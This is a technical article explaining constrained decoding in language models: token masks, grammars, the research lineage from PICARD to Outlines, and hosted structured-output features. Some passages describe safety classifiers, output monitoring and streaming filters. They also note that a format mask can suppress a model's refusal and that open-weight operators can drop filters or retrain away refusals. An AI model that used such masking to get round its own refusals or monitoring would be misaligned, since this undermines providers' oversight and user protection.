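# Constrained decoding in language models and its interaction with content filtering and monitoring

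## How a model writes text, and where format rules and safety filters act

Constrained decoding forces a large language model to write its output in a required form, most often JSON, a plain-text notation for data that nearly every programming language can read. Developers want a fixed form because another program will often read the output directly. If a developer uses a model to extract a customer's name and email address from a message, the two values have to appear in the same labelled places every time, and a friendly opening sentence before them can crash the program that reads them. The companies that host language models also apply safety measures to this output by training models to decline some requests, running filters that block content, and monitoring for signs of misuse.

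### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often part of a word or a run of several characters. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, in current models often more than 100,000. Given the text so far, the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities. For a token *i* with logit *z*ᵢ,

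*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, "I", "{" and "[", with logits 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

Sampling picks one token from this distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, which here is always "I". A random draw gives "{" one time in five. Two common settings change the distribution before the draw. Temperature divides every logit by a constant, and at a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "I" rises to about 0.91. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total; at 0.9 it keeps "I" and "{" and drops "[". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how large the effect on prose can be with the prompt "Once upon a time". Greedy decoding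 continues with a young girl in a small village, while top-p sampling at temperature 1 continues with rivers running backwards and fish learning to fly.

The system adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of its answer or something else stops it. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists several other reasons for stopping, including a token limit, a developer-chosen stop sequence, and a refusal. In the ordinary loop the model never goes back to correct a token, so one misplaced comma near the start can make the whole answer unreadable to a JSON parser.

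### The token mask

Constrained decoding adds one step between computing the logits and sampling a token. Software determines which tokens can still lead to an output in the required format and sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity (*Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding*, 2025). Because the exponential of minus infinity is zero, softmax gives those tokens zero probability and divides all the probability among the remaining tokens.

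If the answer in the example has to be a JSON object, which always opens with a curly brace, only "{" is allowed and its probability rises from 0.20 to 1. If the rules also permitted a JSON list, which opens with a square bracket, "{" would have a probability of two thirds and "[" one third, because the relative odds of the allowed tokens stay as the model computed them. The list of allowed tokens is called the token mask, and the software rebuilds it at every step because the valid continuations change as the text grows.

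In this example, the mask removed the model's most probable token, "I". A mask built only from the format removes that token whether it would have begun a harmless answer, such as "I found one address in the message", or a refusal, such as the sample in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), which begins "I'm sorry".

### Schemas and grammars

Software can rule tokens out only if the required form exists as exact rules. Developers usually supply these as a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values of an output, and usually write it in a notation named JSON Schema. OpenAI's announcement uses this one:

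```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": { "value": { "type": "number" } },
  "required": ["value"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

It describes an object with exactly one field, `value`, which must hold a number. For example, `{"value": 12.5}` matches. `{"value": "twelve"}` fails because the quotation marks make the value a string, and `{"value": 12.5, "unit": "kg"}` fails because it adds a field.

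A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid, and services compile schemas into grammars before decoding starts. For the schema above, the main rule is roughly an opening brace, the name `"value"`, a colon, a number, and a closing brace. A second rule defines what counts as a number. OpenAI uses the same schema to show why the mask has to change during decoding: an opening brace is valid at the start of the output but not after `{"val`. A looser grammar allows more options. Under the simple grammar for JSON objects in *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding*, an opening brace may be followed by a quotation mark or, for an empty object, by a closing brace. OpenAI's schema excludes the empty object because `value` is a required field. The list of allowed tokens is harder to compute than these examples suggest. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained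 Decoding* (2025) notes that a model's tokens do not line up with the units of a grammar, so one token may contain both a brace and the quotation mark after it.

A mask restricts the model much more at some steps of an answer than at others. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures the model's remaining freedom by summing the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed tokens at each step. A step with one allowed token contributes zero, and a step with 100,000 contributes about 16.6. Field names and punctuation contribute little, but inside a free-text field almost any token may come next. A schema therefore fixes the structure of an answer but leaves most of the wording in its text fields to the model, so an answer can match its schema and still be false or harmful.

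### Asking, checking and enforcing

A developer can also get JSON from a model in older, simpler ways, by asking for it in the prompt or by checking each answer and resending the request when the check fails. Asking makes the right tokens more likely but leaves the wrong ones possible, and so does training a model on the format. On OpenAI's own benchmark, its newest model at the time, which it had trained to follow complicated schemas, matched them 93% of the time. With constrained decoding added, it matched them 100% of the time.

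Retrying could close much of that gap. If each attempt failed independently, one retry would cut the failures from 7% to about 0.5%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because a model that fails on a schema once is likely to fail on it again. Each retry also adds the time and expense of generating another full answer.

Results also depend on which rules the mask enforces. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compares three conditions on 100 instructions, each with its own schema. For every model tested, a grammar made from the schema did better than a general JSON grammar, which did better than no constraint. A general JSON grammar guarantees output that a parser can read, but not the right fields. The test was small, and the script that turned schemas into grammars failed on some of them, so the test did not fully cover the schema condition.

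If the software computes its masks exactly, any completed output is valid under the grammar. *Decode-Time Grammars* notes that this guarantee is a property of the decoding procedure and does not cover whether the output finishes or whether its content is correct.

Hosted services tend to combine all three methods. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documents a feature that adds a system prompt explaining the expected format, enforces a compiled grammar during decoding, and offers developer libraries that check the result afterwards. These libraries handle rules that the decoder cannot enforce, such as a minimum of 100 for a number. They move the rule from the schema to the field's description, where the model can read it, and helpers that validate responses then check the returned value against the rule.

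### One request through a hosted service

In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a developer sends a model an email in which John Smith expresses interest in an enterprise plan and wants a demonstration. The developer asks for four fields: name, email address, plan, and whether he requested a demonstration. Services differ in detail, but the order of events is broadly as follows.

First, a safety classifier checks the prompt. The classifier is a separate model or component that scores text against a content policy. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each of which rates text as safe, low, medium or high in severity. The system filters at the medium threshold by default, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. If a prompt fails the check, the system returns an HTTP 400 error, the standard web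 code for a bad request, instead of an answer.

John Smith's email passes the input filter. The model then computes logits for the first token, the mask removes every token that cannot begin the object, and the sampler picks one of the remaining tokens. These steps repeat for each later token. The format leaves the model almost no choice of field names, but the model has to work out the plan's name from the email.

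Next, the output check applies classifiers to the answer, and the service delivers it either whole or in chunks streamed while the model is still writing. Each chunk in OpenAI's *Streaming events* has a field for the reason the text ended. Microsoft's service sets this field to `content_filter` when the filter has removed something.

If Microsoft's output filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering, and the response includes an error notice that the developer's code has to look for. Microsoft separately monitors use of the service for violations of its terms. An output monitor is any process that reads outputs to detect problems, whether it blocks them or only records them.

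Who controls these steps depends on who runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, which makes them its operator.

| Step | Developer on a hosted service | Provider of the service | Operator of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | Adjusts it within the provider's limits | Runs it and sets the defaults | Decides whether to have one |
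| Model | Picks one and writes the prompt | Holds the weights | Picks one and can retrain it |
| Mask | Supplies the schema | Runs the software and decides which schemas it accepts | Controls it fully |
| Sampling | Changes the settings on offer | Decides which settings to offer | Controls it fully |
| Output check | Adjusts it within the provider's limits | Runs it and sets the defaults | Decides whether to have one |
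| Delivery | Chooses whole or streamed | Can stop it at any point | Controls it fully |

The provider can tightly limit what customers change. In an older guide, *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft directs customers who want modified filters to an application form. An operator needs no such approval, and the tools for the mask are freely available. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) describes constrained decoding in vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, three widely used programs for serving models. A downloaded model's built-in safety measure is its training to refuse, which an operator can weaken by retraining.

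### Model refusals and classifier stops

A request can fail to produce the answer the developer wanted for two different safety reasons. In a model refusal, the model declines because of its training, writing the refusal one token at a time in the same loop that would have produced an answer. In a classifier stop, a safety classifier blocks the response or cuts it off, though the model's own output may contain no sign of a refusal.

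Constrained decoding can block a model's refusal, because the refusal consists of tokens and a mask can rule them out. The service therefore has to leave the model some way to refuse. A classifier stops the output from outside the generation loop, so no mask can prevent the stop, which can come anywhere, including halfway through a field.

Providers use the word "refusal" differently, which makes it easy to confuse a refusal written by the model with an intervention by a filter. In OpenAI's interface, a `refusal` value contains a refusal that the model wrote, while OpenAI's *Cancel a response* lists `content_filter` as one reason a response may be incomplete. In Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the stop reason `refusal` means that a classifier intervened, and a refusal written by the model arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic's documentation is not consistent, since its guide to structured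 outputs lists the same stop reason under cases where its model, Claude, refuses a request.

The point at which a classifier acts depends on how the service delivers the answer. If the developer asked for the whole answer at once, the service can check the finished text and withhold all of it. Microsoft's filter normally returns no content when it blocks such an answer, although a long response may occasionally come back in part. If the answer is streamed, some of the text may reach the user before the classifier acts. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes that developers can choose between. The default holds back each group of chunks until the scan has finished, which adds delay. The other sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background, so inappropriate text may appear before the filter blocks the rest.

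A person can still read a paragraph of prose that is cut off mid-stream, but John Smith's record might end at `{"name": "John Smith", "email": "jo`, which no JSON parser will accept. In *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output.

Format enforcement is meant to guarantee the shape of an answer, but safety measures must be able to withhold that answer or stop it partway, so providers make exceptions to the guarantee. OpenAI guarantees that a response will match the schema only if it contains no refusal and is not interrupted. Anthropic states that a refusal message "takes precedence over schema constraints". The developer's code therefore has to check how a response ended before parsing it. Checking for HTTP errors is not enough, because Anthropic returns status 200, the code for success, when a classifier stops a response.

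## Turning a grammar into a list of allowed tokens, 2021 to 2023

Building a token mask means deciding, at every step, which of tens of thousands of tokens could still lead to a valid output. Four papers from 2021 to 2023 showed how to do this for ordinary language models. The first covered a single database language, and the last gave a general method that does most of the computation before the model starts generating text.

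### Checking SQL while the model writes it

The first of these papers, *PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021), dealt with translating English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Models often made mistakes such as misspelling a column name, which prevent a database from running the query. Earlier researchers had restricted models to valid SQL, but according to *PICARD*, their methods needed a custom vocabulary or model architecture. Other teams generated many complete queries and discarded the invalid ones, in one case keeping 100 candidates per question.

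PICARD works with an unmodified model. At each step it adds each of the few most probable tokens to the query so far and runs each result through a parser, a program that checks text against a grammar. Tokens that fail get a score of minus infinity, as do all tokens outside the top few. Even in its loosest mode, which checks only individual words, PICARD stopped a model from generating a query for a column named `cell_phone` in a database whose column was `cell_number`. In its strictest mode it also checks that each column belongs to a table that the query uses.

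Scholak and colleagues tested PICARD on Spider, a set of questions about databases not seen in training. Without PICARD, 12% of the queries from T5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, failed to run, compared with 2% that were unusable with it. The share of queries that returned the right result on the hidden test set rose from 70.1% to 75.1%. The average time per query rose from 2.5 to 3.1 seconds. Running the same checks only on finished queries helped much less.

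In the remaining 2%, the search ended without finding a valid query. PICARD checks only a few top-ranked tokens at each step, so all of them can fail even when a lower-ranked token is valid.

### A test for any language

PICARD's parser handled only SQL, and its models were fine-tuned on SQL questions. In *Synchromesh*, Poesia, Polozov and colleagues (2022) separated the rules of the output language from the decoding procedure. For each language, an expert writes a completion engine that takes a partial program and returns a pattern for what may come next, while the rest of the decoder stays the same. They wrote engines for SQL, the chart language Vega-Lite and SMCalFlow, a language for calendar requests.

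To test a token, the decoder appends it to the text so far and checks whether any continuation could make the result valid. Suppose the text is `{"ok":` and the engine's pattern for the next item is `true` or `false`. The token `tr` passes because adding `ue` would complete `true`, while `tx` fails because no continuation would produce either word. Poesia and colleagues compute the set of possible continuations with the Brzozowski derivative, a technique from 1964, and reject a token when the set is empty.

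An engine can also enforce rules that depend on what names refer to. If a query has introduced `T1` as a short name for a table of flights, the SQL engine allows only columns of that table after `T1.`. An ordinary SQL grammar cannot express this rule, because the permitted names depend on the database and on an earlier part of the query.

The results below compare each model with and without the constraints. A valid output is one that parses, passes type checks and runs.

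| Language and model | Valid, without | Valid, with | Correct, without | Correct, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, GPT-3 175B | 49% | 73% | 28% | 35% |
| SQL, Codex | 73% | 85% | 56% | 61% |
| Vega-Lite, GPT-3 13B | 55% | 100% | 14% | 17% |
| SMCalFlow, Codex | 79% | 97% | 45% | 46% |

Validity rose far more than correctness. In one case, GPT-3 wrote `scatterplot`, which is not a Vega-Lite chart type, and the constraint led it to the valid type `point`. But the user had asked for a separate chart for each origin, and the model still produced a single chart with coloured points.

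The paper also reports that Codex needed three attempts per SQL question to reach an 85% chance of at least one valid query. If the attempts were independent and each had the 73% success rate in the table, two would have given about 93%. The attempts used random sampling, which may have lowered the single-attempt rate, but the gap suggests that the same questions kept failing.

The constraints added an average of 8% to GPT-3's generation time. Poesia and colleagues could access the models only through OpenAI's public API, so they applied the constraints with logit bias, an API option that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens.

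### The general algorithm

Later systems differ mainly in how fast they carry out step 2 of this loop, which starts with a parser in its initial state.

1. The model computes logits for the next token.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, the software checks whether the parser could read the token's characters from its current state and still reach a complete output.
3. Tokens that pass get a 1 in the mask and the others get a 0. The end token passes only if the output is already complete.
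4. The software applies the mask, and the sampler picks one of the remaining tokens.
5. The parser reads the token's characters and moves to a new state. The loop repeats until the sampler picks the end token.

If *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t* and *m*(*t*) is the token's entry in the mask, the sampler draws from

*p̃*(*t*) = *m*(*t*) *p*(*t*) / Σᵤ *m*(*u*) *p*(*u*)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The denominator is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. The mask multiplies probabilities here and not logits. A logit of zero has an exponential of 1, so multiplying logits by zero would leave the forbidden tokens in play.

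This correction applies to one step at a time, so it can distort the probabilities of whole outputs. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports that training models to work within their grammars produced an average gain of 9.8 points under greedy decoding.

### Grammars for tasks other than code

In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning*, Geng and colleagues (2023) wrote grammars for 14 language tasks, most of them unrelated to programming. They wanted a general model to do these tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without separate training for each one.

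In one task the model reads a passage and lists the facts in it as triples of subject, relation and object. Every name must match an entry in Wikidata, a public database. The grammar lists 2.7 million entities from Wikidata, which is far too many to fit in a prompt. The constraint raised the F1 score of LLaMA-33B, an open-weight model, from 17.5 to 36.0. F1 combines the accuracy and completeness of the listed facts into a score out of 100. GenIE, a model trained for this task on a different dataset, scored 34.8.

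A grammar can also change with each input. To decide what "DC" means in a sentence about electricity, the model has to choose a catalogue entry such as "Direct current". Across six datasets, LLaMA-33B averaged 54.1% accuracy with no constraint, 68.2% when the grammar allowed any name in the catalogue, and 80.3% when it allowed only the candidates for the word in question. Some of this last gain comes from having fewer wrong answers to choose from.

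Results were weaker when the model had to represent a sentence's grammatical structure as a labelled tree. Constraining the output with a grammar built from the input sentence raised the share of well-formed trees from 64.2% to 100%. But the F1 score was 54.6, while specialised systems score 95 or above.

Geng and colleagues also found that the highest-scoring output was empty in two of the tasks. They were using beam search, which develops several candidate outputs side by side and ranks them by total probability. An empty output contains only the end token. If that token has a probability of 0.05, the empty output ranks above a correct answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, because 0.8²⁰ is about 0.01. Penalising short outputs fixed the problem.

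Unlike Poesia and colleagues, they considered hosted models such as OpenAI's unusable for this purpose, because the services did not let developers see the full probability distribution or control decoding.

### Preparing the masks in advance

Testing every token at every step takes a lot of computation. OpenAI's GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 200-token answer would require about ten million tests. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) describes a way to do the testing before generation begins. Willard and Louf released the method in an open-source library named Outlines.

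Their main case is the regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. For example, `19[0-9]{2}` matches any year from 1900 to 1999. Software can convert it into a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads characters. One state is the start, and one or more are accepting states, where the text is complete. Because the current state is the automaton's only record of the text, the allowed tokens depend only on that state, and a program can compute them once for each state and store them.

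To build this index, Outlines takes each token in the vocabulary and finds every state that can read its first character. From each of those states, it follows the token's remaining characters. If the automaton can read them all, Outlines adds the token to the list for the starting state. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) adds the condition that the token must end in a live state, one from which the automaton can still reach an accepting state.

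Suppose the output must be either `{"ok":true}` or `{"ok":false}`, and the vocabulary consists of an end token and these ten:

`I`  `{`  `{"`  `"`  `ok`  `":`  `:`  `true`  `false`  `}`

The token `{"` covers an opening brace and the start of the field name, and `":` covers the end of the name and the colon. The finished index looks like this.

| Text so far | Allowed tokens |
|---|---|
| nothing | `{` and `{"` |
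| `{` | `"` |
| `{"` | `ok` |
| `{"ok` | `"` and `":` |
| `{"ok"` | `:` |
| `{"ok":` | `true` and `false` |
| `{"ok":true` or `{"ok":false` | `}` |
| `{"ok":true}` or `{"ok":false}` | the end token |

The automaton also has states for texts such as `{"o`, but no token in this vocabulary ends there. The texts ending in `true` and `false` share a row because the same continuation completes both.

The token `"` appears in two rows because the automaton accepts a quotation mark after both `{` and `{"ok`. The token `":` appears only in the row for `{"ok` because, after `{`, the automaton accepts the quotation mark but not the colon that follows it.

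During generation, the decoder only has to look up the current row. Suppose that at the start the model gives `I` a probability of 0.70, `{"` 0.15, `{` 0.05 and other tokens the remaining 0.10. The two allowed tokens add up to 0.20, so masking the rest raises `{"` to 0.75 and `{` to 0.25. If the sampler picks `{"`, the next row allows only `ok`, so `ok` is chosen whatever its original probability was. The row after that allows `"` and `":`. If the sampler picks `":`, the model might then give `true` 0.54 and `false` 0.36, which become 0.6 and 0.4 after masking. This is the only step at which the model's probabilities affect the content. The closing brace and the end token follow.

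With the index, the average time to find the allowed tokens no longer depends on vocabulary size. Willard and Louf timed Outlines against guidance, a Microsoft library that at the time matched the output from its beginning and went through the whole vocabulary at every step. Guidance's running time grew much faster as outputs got longer. Willard and Louf used one run per setting and acknowledged a possible configuration mistake, so their comparison is better evidence of how running time grows than of the exact times.

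One of the paper's examples also unintentionally shows the method's limits. When asked what year Noam Chomsky was born, GPT-2 wrote a rambling passage that put his birth in about 1895, near Paris. When restricted to a pattern that accepts only years in the 1900s, it answered 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

Regular expressions remain useful for formats with a limited structure. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) translates the published specifications of web services into regular expressions and applies them while a model writes code that calls those services. These constraints removed all illegal addresses, request methods and arguments. When the model had to write the whole call, they also roughly tripled the number of correct calls on one set of 395 tasks. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient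 Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) applies automata to models that do not write strictly from left to right.

### Tokens do not line up with grammar symbols

The procedure that defines the model's tokens does not use the grammar's symbols, such as braces, field names and keywords. Poesia and colleagues note that a long quoted text may be one symbol in SQL but many tokens for the model, while one token may close several parentheses.

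Willard and Louf illustrate the problem with a short Python function, `def foo(): pass`, split into the tokens `d`, `ef`, a space followed by `f`, `oo(`, `):`, a space, and `pass`. After the third token the text is `def f`, and an ordinary parser would take `f` as the function's name. The next token, `oo(`, completes the name `foo` and opens the parentheses. After `f`, a decoder therefore has to allow for the name either continuing or being complete.

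A decoder that ignores the mismatch might treat a symbol as finished too early. It would then reject `oo(`, making the name `foo` harder or impossible to write. It might also check only the first character of each token. In the earlier example, it would then accept `":` after `{`, and no later token could repair the resulting `{":`.

A stricter decoder might accept only tokens that fit inside a single symbol. In the example it would ban `{"` and `":`. The output would still be valid JSON, but at the first step the decoder would discard a token to which the model gave three times the probability of the alternative. The model would then have to continue from a token sequence that may have been rare in its training data, which can affect everything it writes afterwards.

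The same text can also have several tokenisations. Each of the two answers in the example has four, because the decoder can use one or two tokens for the opening and one or two for the end of the field name. The index handles all of them because its automaton processes characters regardless of token boundaries.

Geng and colleagues instead converted the grammar's symbols into tokens before decoding, which fixes one way of splitting each piece of text. Three opening square brackets in a row might reach the decoder as one, two or three tokens, and a grammar that lists only one of these splits would reject the others even though the text is identical. They avoided this by adding spaces between the brackets, so that each bracket had to be its own token. They admitted that the fix was unprincipled and depended on the tokeniser.

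These errors persisted in later software. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* calls the mismatch the main source of complexity in such systems and reports that some existing tools masked valid tokens or never finished preparing simple grammars. A wrongly masked token is hard to notice from the outside because the model writes something else that is valid, so the developer still sees a well-formed answer.

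### Nesting needs a stack

JSON lists can contain other lists, to any depth, and every opening bracket must have a matching closing bracket. A finite automaton cannot enforce this at every depth because its fixed number of states limits how many open brackets it can track.

A finite automaton cannot check that brackets match if they can be nested to any depth. Suppose an automaton has ten states, and consider the eleven texts made of zero to ten opening brackets. At least two of them must leave the automaton in the same state, say those with three and seven brackets. From then on, the automaton accepts the same continuations for both. If it accepts three closing brackets after the first text, as it should, it must also accept them after the second, which leaves four lists open. Adding more states only moves the problem to deeper nesting. An automaton can handle a schema with a fixed maximum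 depth, but it needs separate states for each level.

A context-free grammar can express unlimited nesting because its rules can refer to themselves. For example, a rule can define a list as an opening bracket, some items and a closing bracket, where an item may itself be a list. OpenAI gives this as its reason for compiling schemas into context-free grammars. One of its examples describes a web page as a component with a list of children, each a component with its own children.

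To follow such rules, a parser needs a stack, a list that it adds to and removes from only at the top. It adds an entry when it reads an opening bracket and removes that entry when it reads the matching closing bracket. An automaton with a stack is called a pushdown automaton.

The stack makes masks much harder to prepare in advance. A decoder using a finite automaton needs one list of allowed tokens per state, but with a stack the allowed tokens may also depend on the entries below the top, and there is no limit to the number of possible stacks. For example, the token `]]` is valid after `[[1` but not after `[1`, where only one list is open. In both cases the parser has just read a number inside a list, so it has to look further down the stack to tell them apart. Willard and Louf sketched an extension of their index that stores the required stack entries along with each token, but their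 timings covered only regular expressions.

The work is therefore done during generation again. *SynCode* (2024) points out that grammar checks typically run one after another on a CPU, while the model runs on a much faster GPU, so the checks add to the total time. Larger grammars can add more. Geng and colleagues measured an extra 1 to 4 milliseconds per token in two of their tasks, but 69 milliseconds for the grammar with millions of Wikidata names, which was more than the 54 milliseconds per token that LLaMA-7B itself took.

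Doing more of the work in advance moves the delay to the start. Willard and Louf called the time for building their index "effectively irrelevant", which is reasonable when a developer uses one format for thousands of requests, but less so when formats keep changing. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* reports that earlier tools for context-free grammars took more than a second per token during generation or more than 30 minutes to prepare. Faster engines have since cut these times sharply.

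### The tools that spread the method

Most developers first encountered constrained decoding through free software. Besides guidance and Outlines, an important example was llama.cpp, which runs open-weight models on a user's own computer. In September 2023, Willison (2023) wrote in *Using llama-cpp-python grammars to generate JSON* that llama.cpp had recently added the ability to control any model's output with a grammar. Developers write the rules in a notation called GBNF, and llama.cpp's *GBNF Guide* suggests using it to make a model produce valid JSON or speak only in emojis. The documentation of the parsing package tabnas lists several other programs that accept GBNF, including vLLM and SGLang.

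llama.cpp's documentation warns that repeating an optional item many times in a grammar, as in `x? x? x?`, can make sampling extremely slow, and recommends `x{0,N}` instead. The two are equivalent, but the repeated form probably makes the parser track many ways of matching the same text.

llama.cpp can also convert a subset of JSON Schema into a grammar automatically. It uses the schema only for the mask and does not add it to the prompt. Unless the developer's prompt describes the fields, each field name enters the model's context only when the mask forces the model to write it.

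## Guaranteed schemas in hosted services, 2023 to 2026

By late 2023, anyone running an open-weight model could force its output to follow a grammar. Customers of hosted services had to wait for providers to build this feature, because the provider runs the decoding loop. The first versions fell well short of guaranteeing that output would match the developer's schema.

### From JSON mode to Structured Outputs

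In 2023 OpenAI offered two features for producing output that programs could read. With function calling, a developer describes functions, such as a database search, and the model writes a JSON object with the arguments for one of them. The developer's code then runs the function. The description includes a schema for the arguments, but at the time nothing stopped the model from leaving out a required argument. The other feature was JSON mode, which OpenAI introduced at its DevDay conference that year. It ensures that a completed answer parses as JSON, but it takes no schema, so the model can still choose the wrong field names.

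OpenAI warns that JSON mode may also produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit if no message asks for JSON. The likely cause is that JSON permits any amount of whitespace between its symbols. A model that would otherwise write prose assigns little probability to an opening brace, so a space or a line break may be the most likely token left after masking at every step. To catch this omission early, the API returns an error unless the word "JSON" appears in the model's context.

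On 6 August 2024 OpenAI launched Structured Outputs, which guarantees that output matches the developer's schema. Developers can apply it to the arguments of a function or to the model's reply. OpenAI credited Outlines, guidance and three other open-source libraries as inspiration.

On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, gpt-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, matched fewer than 40% of the schemas. The newly trained gpt-4o-2024-08-06 matched 93% without constraints and 100% with them, so most of the gain came from better training rather than constrained decoding. These figures describe models that are now more than two years old. At launch, the guarantee did not cover parallel function calls, which might not match their schemas.

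Google had an equivalent for its Gemini models by October 2024. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of constrained decoding software, tested the version from that month. Anthropic followed with a beta version labelled 13 November 2025. The feature has since left beta, and Anthropic now offers it on all its models, both for replies and for the inputs to tools (functions that the model can call).

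These features differ in which schemas they accept. They also differ by vendor and version in how strictly they enforce a schema, according to *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, a 2026 study of models that receive a schema only in their prompt.

### Why services accept only part of JSON Schema

Programs mostly use JSON Schema to check finished documents, where a validator can compare any part with any other. A decoder has to determine at every token whether the text so far can still become valid, which is much harder for some rules.

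The keyword `uniqueItems`, for example, requires every item in a list to be different. A validator can check this by comparing the items, but a context-free grammar cannot compare each new item with all the earlier ones in a list of any length. None of the six engines that Geng and colleagues examined supported this keyword.

Other rules are possible but can require many states. For example, an automaton can check whether a whole number is a multiple of 7 by reading it digit by digit and tracking the remainder after division by 7. If the remainder so far is *r* and the next digit is *d*, the new remainder is that of 10*r* + *d*. For 35, the digit 3 leaves a remainder of 3, and the digit 5 then gives 10 × 3 + 5 = 35, which leaves 0. This takes only seven states, one for each remainder, but the same method needs 1,001 states for multiples of 1,001.

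OpenAI accepts this kind of rule and Anthropic does not, so the boundary between supported and unsupported rules is partly an engineering choice. Anthropic leaves a minimum of 100 to its developer libraries, even though enforcing it for ordinary whole numbers would need only a short pattern, a non-zero digit followed by at least two more.

OpenAI says it leaves out some schema features for performance or technical reasons, and Anthropic says its complexity limits protect against excessive compilation times. A provider that guarantees output will match a schema also has to be careful about rules it can enforce only in part. Both services return an error when a schema contains an unsupported feature, so the developer learns of the problem before the model generates any output.

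The table compares the current limits in the two companies' guides. An enum is a fixed list of permitted values.

| Feature of the schema | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Optional fields | None, because every field is mandatory | Up to 24 per request |
| Fields that allow several types | Accepted | Up to 16 per request |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | Accepted | Rejected |
| Number ranges and multiples | Accepted | Rejected |
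| List length | Minimum and maximum | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| Field names not in the schema | Never allowed | Never allowed |
| Size | 5,000 properties, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 enum values | Unpublished limits on the compiled grammar |

OpenAI now supports more JSON Schema features than it did in late 2024. The checklist that Geng and colleagues compiled from documentation at that time showed no OpenAI support for text patterns, number ranges or limits on list length. OpenAI now supports all three, except in fine-tuned models.

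Anthropic also allows at most 20 strict tools, whose inputs must match their schemas, in a request. The limits on optional fields and on fields with several types apply to the total across all strict schemas in the request. A request can satisfy every published limit and still fail, because features such as nesting and optional fields can combine to make a very large grammar. As a last resort, the service stops compiling after 180 seconds. Anthropic advises developers to reserve strict enforcement for tools where a mismatch would do real damage, and to make fields required where they can.

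The ban on undeclared field names can cause problems for programs that use dictionaries, which are objects whose field names are not known in advance, such as a table of word counts. Anthropic's Python and TypeScript libraries convert a dictionary into an object with no declared fields, so the model can only return an empty object, `{}`, whatever the input contains. Anthropic's Java and Ruby libraries raise an error instead. Developers can avoid this by asking for a list of pairs, each with one field for the key and one for the value.

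### The cost of optional fields

Optional fields can make a grammar grow very quickly, which may explain why the limit is as low as 24. The arithmetic below is an illustration, not Anthropic's own calculation.

Suppose a schema has three optional fields, and the model may write them in any order but each only once. Before every new field, the decoder has to know which ones have already appeared, because it can no longer allow those. There are eight possibilities: no fields, any one of the three, any two, or all three. Each extra field doubles the number, because every earlier possibility now exists with and without it. With 24 fields the number is

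2²⁴ = 16,777,216

A finite automaton needs a separate state for each of these sets because any two sets differ in at least one field, which the decoder must allow after one set and forbid after the other. The figure includes only the states between fields, not those needed to write field names and values.

A fixed order avoids the problem. The decoder then needs to know only how far down the list of fields it has come. With 24 fields there are 25 such positions, from none passed to all passed. The decoder must also know whether it has written any field yet, because that determines whether the next one needs a comma before it. That makes at most

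25 × 2 = 50

states, again without counting those for names and values.

OpenAI fixes the order of fields to match the schema, while Anthropic puts the mandatory fields first and then the optional ones, each group in schema order. If a schema lists `notes`, `name`, `email` and `age`, and only `name` and `email` are mandatory, Anthropic's output starts with those two. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) uses a similarly simple structure to convert a large collection of schemas into grammars, turning an object with fixed fields into a chain of rules, each with at most one continuation.

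Anthropic nevertheless tells developers that each optional parameter "roughly doubles a portion of the grammar's state space". If the doubling compounded over 24 fields, it would produce the same 16.8 million states as fields without a fixed order. Anthropic does not explain how it derived this. Its compiler may create separate rules for each combination of present and absent fields, or the doubling may not compound because it affects separate parts of the grammar. A fixed order does not by itself require exponential growth, so the limit probably has more to do with how Anthropic builds its grammars than with optional fields themselves.

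Instead of using a precompiled table, a decoder could compute its mask during generation. It could then allow the fields in any order by keeping one yes-or-no entry for each of the 24 fields. This would need very little memory but more computation at each step.

OpenAI does not support optional fields. A developer who wants one makes the field mandatory and allows its value to be either the usual type or `null`, JSON's marker for an empty value. If John Smith's email contains no phone number, the record contains `"phone": null` instead of leaving the field out. The model must therefore write every field name in every answer, which uses extra tokens when most of the fields are empty.

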